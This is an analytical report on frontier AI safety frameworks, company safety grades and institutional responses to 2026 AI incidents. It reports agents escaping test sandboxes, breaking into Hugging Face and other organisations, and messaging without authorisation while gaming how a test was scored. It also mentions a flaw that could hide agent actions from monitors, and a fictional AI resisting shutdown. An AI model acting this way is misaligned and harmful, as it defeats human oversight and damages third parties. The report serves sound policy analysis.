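At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

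METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in late 2025, or 60% of the 20 signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, five of which had frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed in Seoul but have not published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework that August.

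A published framework may not be in force. In their own assessments for the institute's survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, and Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented. OpenAI said implementation was still in progress, a year after it adopted the current version.

The institute's reviewers also found the frameworks vague about who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. The thresholds rarely include numbers, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had crossed one.

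### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to put the required safeguards in place. On the five levels of seriousness, this was a promise of constraint, though the company had not yet given anything up to keep it.

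Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". It moved its strongest safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In return, it offered more disclosure, including a risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of them.

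Anthropic's reason was that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. If it paused while the others continued, it might lose customers and researchers to less careful companies, and one of those would build a dangerous system first. A pause could then make everyone less safe. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and its pausing would not persuade any of them to stop, both of which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

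One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute replied that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may relax when its competitors do, each has an excuse to follow the least careful one. But the claim that Anthropic's change weakened other companies' frameworks fits the dates poorly. OpenAI added its own clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's change, and Google DeepMind had also dropped its commitment by then.

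The wording about a lead seems to me the weaker part of Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's promise can lapse when several companies are close together, which is also when each has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead.

Three other companies have loosened similar promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay only while it has a significant lead |
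| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "critical" level until safeguards are specified, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | "Would" put development or deployment on hold | First "may", then no commitment |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level and do not release at the high level | Develop or deploy "with mitigations" |

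Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But they wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or specified what would trigger or end a pause. This resembles Miller's race between countries. A conditional offer still has some value, because rivals who can check on each other could accept it.

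Companies have also loosened structures meant to protect them from investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later capped its investors' profits. In 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders, and the nonprofit kept control. Its leaders had said it needed to restructure to raise more money. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, about a year after adopting it. Anthropic has kept a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can eventually choose most of its board, although a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement. Ordinary hopes of profit were enough to make investors put pressure on OpenAI, without Miller's calculation about the end of the world.

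### How outside graders score the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has published four editions of its index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six categories, mostly from public documents. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the categories they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades in each category, then averaged the six results.

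The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July | Existential safety, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
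| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the panel had gained a member since December. The declines at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously.

The existential safety category covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards. None of the nine companies has published a plan that quantifies the chance of losing control. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leaders, which scored higher because of their research and their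 support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause between the two editions, but its grade for existential safety rose from D to D+ and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers liked the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review. A company can therefore improve its grade by describing its precautions more fully, even while promising less.

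Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Some of the indicators are open to the same objection. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call, which the institute organised in October 2025, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that sincerely thinks the risk is small will do badly on these indicators.

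Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises models whose weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, anyone can download for free. Its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and outsiders can inspect the models. Mistral has a fair point about transparency, but users can also remove safeguards, and the company cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

The index also depends on what companies disclose. The four companies that did not return the survey ranked in the bottom four. Careless companies may not answer surveys, or the reviewers may have counted missing answers as failures. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models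 perform in use.

Other graders only partly solve this problem. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for that part of the index, so agreement between the two would not independently confirm either one. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project that compared companies' precautions against extreme risks, was last updated in September 2025.

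### Papers, staff and money

The share of resources a company devotes to safety might be a better measure, but no sound figure for this seems to exist. The best available numbers are counts of published research. The index extends Zach Stein-Perlman's list, compiled for AI Lab Watch, of work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
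|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies had no publications. The top three produced 114 of the 127, about 90%. OpenAI went on publishing after it dissolved the superalignment team, so breaking its promise about computing power did not end its safety research. But the counts do not show how much other research each company did, and a minor paper counts as much as a major one.

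Staffing figures are scarcer. The institute asked companies roughly how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. Z.ai reported more than ten people, but they work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a chatbot's restrictions.

Some companies have announced funding for outside research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an alignment research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. That would pay for 30 specialists for one year at $250,000 each. The index also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has committed $25 billion, but this covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", and the announced total does not show how much will go to each.

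### Admitting the risk and paying for it

The heads of leading AI companies openly say that AI could be catastrophic. Three of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. His warnings grew sharper in the same months that Anthropic weakened its pledge. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but his company has no safety framework and got an F for existential safety.

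AI companies have made some sacrifices, but usually for reasons other than the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, objecting to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It also restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, before releasing a version with more safeguards to the public. The restriction presumably cost it sales, but the immediate danger was cyberattacks. The pauses and shelved releases that began in July 2026 are the clearest candidates for sacrifices made over loss of control.

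Christiano's prediction has been most accurate for control problems that affect a company's own business. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made one of its models too flattering. It also uses one of its most capable models to monitor the coding agents its staff rely on and alert the company when an agent seems to act against a user's intentions. This takes computing power that OpenAI could have sold, but an agent that sabotaged the company's code would also hurt its business.

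OpenAI has done less where caution would mainly delay its own work. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished checking its model only after employees had begun using it widely. A model that could escape or sabotage research might do so before the checks were finished. OpenAI also has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside authority if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Adopting one would burden the company very little unless it built a model that exceeded the limit.

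## How institutions responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. More than three years earlier, two writers had disagreed about how people would react to incidents like this. Most predictions about attention to AI risk are never tested so directly.

### Oil spills and new technologies

*The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is a speculative history in which hackers steal and publish a drug company's AI model in the 2030s, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. A slightly different pathogen could have killed up to two billion. No major law follows, and the public forgets the incident after a week.

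Both incidents that Barnett cited come from the same story. In one, an AI personal assistant apparently tries to start a cult to free it from its data centre. In the other, an AI model hacks a cluster of computers and resists being turned off until people destroy the whole facility. The public soon forgets both, as it would an oil spill.

Hobbhahn thought that even as the technology changed, any politician's post or celebrity's new partner would still push an AI incident off the front page. In Hobbhahn's story, AI systems also produce so much economic value that people tolerate their side effects, and lawmakers are afraid of hurting an industry that pays so much tax. Governments pass some safety laws under public pressure, but the laws achieve almost nothing except improving the politicians' ratings.

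Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He replied that an oil spill upsets people, but they understand it, and it doesn't normally make them worry that spills will multiply. AI was new, poorly understood and improving every year, so he expected harm from it to make people "freak out" more.

The disagreement is about whether people see an incident only as damage, which they can stop thinking about once it is cleaned up, or also as a sign of what next year's systems might do, which gives them a reason to stay worried.

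Oil spills are not forgotten as quickly as the story suggests. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 was in the news for months and led the US government to suspend deepwater drilling. Regulators and courts can also keep dealing with an incident for years after it leaves the headlines, so the length of news coverage is a poor guide to what institutions do.

Neither writer gave a probability or said how long attention would have to last. Hobbhahn was not confident in the story's details. In April 2023 he added that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s would probably happen before 2030.

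### A forecast of three days of headlines

A Manifold question, *When will an AI-related event dominate the mainstream news cycle*, is closer to a measurable test. It resolves to the first year in which a story about AI leads the news at two or more major outlets for three days in a row. A copy of the page from October 2025 shows traders giving 2026 a 44% chance, far more than any other year, with 15% for 2027 and 3% for "never". The displayed probabilities add up to 106%, so the 44% is about 42% after rescaling. Apparently only 16 people had traded.

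The story must concern what an AI system can do, what it did or what happened as a result. New regulation, congressional hearings, product releases and chief executives' warnings don't count, which rules out much of the AI news of autumn 2026. The July break-in is the right kind of event, but the details became public in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, and the detailed reports appeared on 26 August.

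Even a clear "yes" for 2026 would not settle the argument between the two writers. An AI that solved a famous mathematical problem could also meet the criteria, but that would show amazement more than alarm. A story that led the news for three days and then vanished would resolve the question "yes" and still fit the pattern Hobbhahn predicted.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. That is a form of reward gaming, one of the three ideas that Rohin Shah in 2020 wanted researchers to understand.

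At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI also revealed that its agents had probed US government websites, and one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

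These events were much milder than the pathogen in Hobbhahn's story. People stopped the intrusions, so they don't meet the "strict" definition of loss of control, the one that matches existential risk. 2026 is therefore a hard test of Schubert's view, because he predicted that much greater harm would cause alarm.

### From the first pause to the first deadlines

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

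On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He summarises its three proposed steps in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. A letter from employees has a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*.

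Governments and legislators did most of what they did in the following weeks. The table shows what each response mainly addressed.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Security and control of agents |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Loss of control |
| 23 September | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic brief the UN Security Council | Severe risks from AI |
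| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence | Loss of control |
| 25 September | The US announces an AI dialogue and incident channel with China | Incidents and security |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Security and control of agents |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Control of the model |
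| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Control of models, through audits |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Company conduct and liability |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | American leadership in AI |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own task force | Misuse, fraud and security |
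| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay and a waiting period | Loss of control |
| Early December | Three strong frontier AI bills are before Congress | Dangerous models, including self-improving ones |

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the technology executives urged the United Nations to act on the day of the UN briefing. Sanders's bill would ban AI "superintelligence" and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as leading progressives trying to ban one type of AI while people in industry and government were calling for a pause.

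The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. This is one of the clearest cases of a company giving up a planned release because of a control problem. Customers would also object to a model that exceeds its limits, so the decision also fits Paul Christiano's expectation that companies will fix control problems that hurt their business.

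Some entries in the table were not reactions to the July break-in. Axios reported that the FTC had been investigating AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic's November delay may not have been a reaction to it either. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay.

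### What the American government was worried about

The people who cited loss of control as a concern were mostly company executives and legislators who lacked the votes to pass a law. The Trump administration's measures had other aims. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump formed the force the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the force's job is to coordinate the federal government so that America keeps its lead in AI, and that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape control and destroy humanity.

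The Justice Department's task force has even less to do with existential risk. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a memorandum about the misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. These threats all involve people using AI, whereas in July the agents themselves caused the trouble. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

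The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the response most closely related to the July incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed it, promising internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent board committee to oversee the work. In December the White House described controls that would "monitor the alignment of models" and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration was therefore asking companies to guard against a small-scale loss of control of AI, even though the president dismisses the fear of losing control. But in that statement the White House did not tie these controls to extinction or permanent loss of control, so the accord does not count as attention to existential risk.

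On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the order places no requirements on private companies and carries no penalties. The order resembles the empty safety measures in Hobbhahn's story, although nobody presented it as a safety measure. Its most practical provision gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which would not change any law unless Congress adopted it.

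The accord is also voluntary, but it may matter more in court. Arnold & Porter point out that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an AI agent damaged a business, for example, a lawyer could ask why its developer had no outside auditor when six large companies had promised to hire one.

### The company pauses

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, eleven days after the incident that prompted its September pause. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. It barred internet access when training resumed.

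The Straits Times reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

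Anthropic's measures came later and were meant to last longer. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

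Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei thinks AI could soon be capable of this. He recommended that the law require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his own company will.

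Reuters reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, 14 days without any AI help would set Anthropic back by about a week. The actual loss would be smaller because Anthropic can keep using its older models during the wait. Amodei defends the wait on the grounds that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that the period may grow.

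*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The post notes that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, before and after the 26 October filing that told investors about the delay. The critic still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

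Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Investors did not seem to mind, since the price rose that day, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares at the same time. The delay probably counts as a modest constraint, because Anthropic accepted some cost and named loss of control as the reason, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept a large cost.

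Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators lasted better. The company agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, which published its first findings in November. Amodei now wants a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, limit the speed of self-improvement, and provide a way to pace frontier development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

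### The accord and the new Congress

After the White House Accord was signed, officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The wording on committee meetings leaves room for delay, and the accord remains voluntary.

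The Super Intelligence Force also began work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies in mid-October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Counting from that report, the 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. These dates make it easy to check whether the attention lasts, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor, even if they cannot see how good the audit is.

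Proposals in Congress became stronger after the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate draft of September, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Distinctive feature |
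|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, set a minimum level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other provision in the three bills comes as close to addressing the risk of losing control of AI. The act was also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome the bill, call that "a very, very long wait" given how quickly AI is improving.

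None of the three had passed by early December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override him.

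WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that legislators had not agreed on the main ideas for a law or on whether it should override state rules. Trump still objected to anything that might hinder the industry. But Nat Purser, an advocate of compulsory audits, was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because several states had begun passing their own laws.

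The elections also show that little of the concern about AI is about losing control of it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Gallup found in October that voters cared most about the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Both findings can be true, because voters can call several things a major factor and the exit poll combined AI with data centres in one question. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs that includes protections for households against the cost of powering data centres.

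### Downs's cycle

By December, attention had lasted about five months since the break-in, much longer than the few days in Hobbhahn's story. It could still fade. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. In his "issue-attention cycle", public interest in a problem passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention.
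2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and another issue replaces it.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, although the agencies and programmes created earlier often survive.

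The autumn of 2026 had features of the second and third stages. Voters, executives and legislators were alarmed, but they were already arguing about the drawbacks of responding. Trump regards AI as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market, and Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. There was also a rival story, as the most heated hearings in Congress in early December were about the relationship between the head of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and a suspected Chinese agent.

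Senator Elizabeth Warren used the Nvidia scandal to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves. Her argument also applies to dangerous AI, because it is a reason not to rely on a voluntary accord.

Downs thought interest in a problem was most likely to fade when it hurt only a minority, its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and it had stopped being exciting. Rogue agents meet the first two conditions, because they have directly harmed few people and the industry that builds them enriches investors, but they don't meet the third while new models keep surprising people. Downs also expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about most problems, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone and people could blame a few wealthy villains for it, and both reasons apply at least as well to AI.

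The fifth stage matters most for institutions. If the accord's auditors, METR's evaluators and the Super Intelligence Force are still operating in 2028, they could affect AI companies even if the public has lost interest. A law would be harder to drop than a voluntary accord, but Congress had not passed one by early December. Campaigners can also keep public attention on an issue. In December a new group, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

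### What one year can show

So far, events support Schubert. Mild incidents led to pauses, investigations and bills, and people kept talking about what future systems might do, which is the mechanism he described. Hobbhahn was more accurate about the quality of the response, because by December the incidents had not led the American government to adopt a binding safety rule.

It is less clear how much the incidents caused the response, because AI systems were also improving quickly. Reuters attributes recent warnings from researchers to signs that recursive self-improvement could arrive within years. Earlier in the autumn, people close to the Senate talks had pointed to a researcher's resignation as a cause. At least one frontier AI bill dates from June, the month before the break-in, and an election was approaching.

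As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks Schubert and Hobbhahn are equally likely to be right, and that a response this large had an 80% chance if Schubert was right and a 20% chance if Hobbhahn was. After seeing the response, the reader should be 80% confident in Schubert. But if improvements in AI and an election would have produced a similar response half the time even if Hobbhahn was right, that confidence should be only about 62% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5)).

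The content of each response helps show whether the incidents or growing AI capabilities prompted it. OpenAI's September pause followed directly from a model's escape, and the accord's wording about models entering systems unexpectedly describes almost exactly what happened in July, so the incidents probably caused or shaped both. Limits on recursive self-improvement respond to something that had not happened yet, so growing capabilities explain them better.

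It is also too early to tell whether 2026 was the warning shot in Shah's forecast, since he allowed 1 to 10 years for concern to spread from influential researchers to the rest of the field. Yudkowsky had said there would never be a shared sign that AGI was close, and the incidents did not provide one. In December, the American president still did not share Amodei's fear that AI could escape human control.

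The main limit of the evidence from 2026 is that it cannot show whether people get used to such incidents. The July attack was new, and Schubert had expected alarm partly because such incidents would be new. Hobbhahn describes a 2030s in which AI systems misbehave all the time, usually for reasons nobody understands, and each incident competes for attention with many others. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October, and most of those notices did not become widely known.

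## How well the indicators measure seriousness

By the end of 2026, speeches, signatures, hearings, budgets, laws and paused training runs could all be cited as evidence that institutions took existential risk from AI seriously. A sceptic could explain most of this evidence in other ways. The table applies five tests to assess what each kind can show.

| Indicator | About existential risk in particular? | Costs the institution anything? | Easy to game? | Lasts? | Comparable across countries? |
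|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Often unclear | Almost nothing | Very | No | Poorly |
| Signatures | Yes, if the text is | Little | Yes | On paper | Yes, for one text |
| Expert surveys | Can be | Nothing | Through wording | Only if repeated | Partly |
| Polls | Rarely | Nothing | Through wording | Opinion can shift in months | Only with identical questions |
| Hearings | Sometimes | Scarce time | Somewhat | Days | With shared categories |
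| Budgets | Rarely | Money | By relabelling | Until the next budget | As a share of spending |
| Laws | Usually one aim of many | Effort and political risk | Through exemptions | Until repeal | With difficulty |
| Company grades | In one category | Depends on the grader | By disclosing more | Until the next edition | Not designed for states |
| Costly acts | Only if the motive is clear | Yes | By exaggerating the cost | Often only weeks | With difficulty |

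No indicator passes all five tests, and the first two tend to conflict. The 2023 extinction statement explicitly names extinction, but signing it required almost no sacrifice. The EU's AI Act can cost companies a lot of money, but preventing loss of control is only one of its many aims. The conflict probably arises because one person can sign a sentence about extinction, whereas a law needs a majority, and legislators who worry about fraud or children will want it to cover those too. The best evidence is therefore an act that requires sacrifice, together with a reason the institution gave for it at the time.

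Word counts are the easiest indicator to distort. President Trump's order to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" should make "super intelligence" far more common in federal documents after September 2026, even if no one has become more worried. A ministry can move its cybersecurity staff into an AI institute and report their salaries as new spending on AI. A company's grade can rise when it discloses more, as Anthropic's did even though it had weakened its pledge to pause.

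Surveys can mislead even when nobody tries to manipulate them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a report on a panel of experts, has been corrected to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matches the state of AI. An earlier version presented the 23% as an ordinary probability. These are different measures, because an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

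### Counting hearings and laws

Political scientists have long measured what governments pay attention to without trying to judge whether they are sincere. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones founded the Policy Agendas Project in 1993 to track what the US government has paid attention to since the Second World War. Its coders assign every congressional hearing and law to one of more than 200 subtopics, grouped under about 20 major topics such as defence and health. They apply the same codes to every year, so anyone can compare the share of hearings on energy in 1975 with the share in 2015. Related projects in more than twenty countries use a common version of the codes.

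Hearings measure seriousness better than speeches do because committees have limited time. A hearing on AI leaves less time for other subjects, and AI's share of hearings can rise only if another subject's share falls.

The codes are too coarse to isolate existential risk from AI. A general hearing on AI would probably go under computers, along with hearings on internet security, while one on autonomous weapons would go under defence. Gallup's technology category has the same problem. The codes also record the subject of a hearing but not what people said about it, so a hearing at which every witness dismissed extinction would count the same as one at which every witness predicted it.

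Baumgartner and Jones's best-known finding is that attention and spending barely change in most years and occasionally jump. In 2003 Jones and two colleagues reported that this pattern grows stronger as policy moves from hearings to laws to budgets. They attributed this to friction, because a committee can hold a hearing fairly easily but a law has to get past both chambers of Congress and the president.

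They measured the pattern with kurtosis, which is high when a series combines many small changes with a few very large ones. Suppose one budget stays flat for nine years and then doubles, while another alternates between falling by 20% and rising by 40%. Over ten years, both have an average annual change of 10% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. But the first has a kurtosis of about 8 and the second has a kurtosis of 1, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

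If AI policy behaves like the first budget, the lack of a federal law for several years is weaker evidence than it seems that there won't be one. A rise in hearings might give some warning of a jump, but many subjects get hearings for years without getting a law.

### The United Kingdom in 2023 and 2026

Britain is a useful case because its government acted early and a new government later took office. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

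In a paper published the same month, the Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems, which is a cautious acknowledgement of the risk. The government's public register of national risks, from August 2023, was less clear. It gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, but classed AI as a "chronic" risk and gave it no likelihood, so a British version of Barnett's question would probably not have been scored either.

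How much of a priority Sunak seems to have made the risk depends on the indicator used. He put considerable effort into an international summit on it, but his five published priorities for 2023 were inflation, growth, debt, hospital waiting lists and small boats crossing the Channel.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's programme, said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". No bill followed, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. British researchers who use the Policy Agendas codes count statements in the King's Speech, so the promise would still register as attention.

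In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in its announcement it stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The name change was a poor indicator of the government's interest in the risk of losing control of AI, because the institute continued to study that risk and created the alignment research fund to which OpenAI later contributed. By 2025 the institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year.

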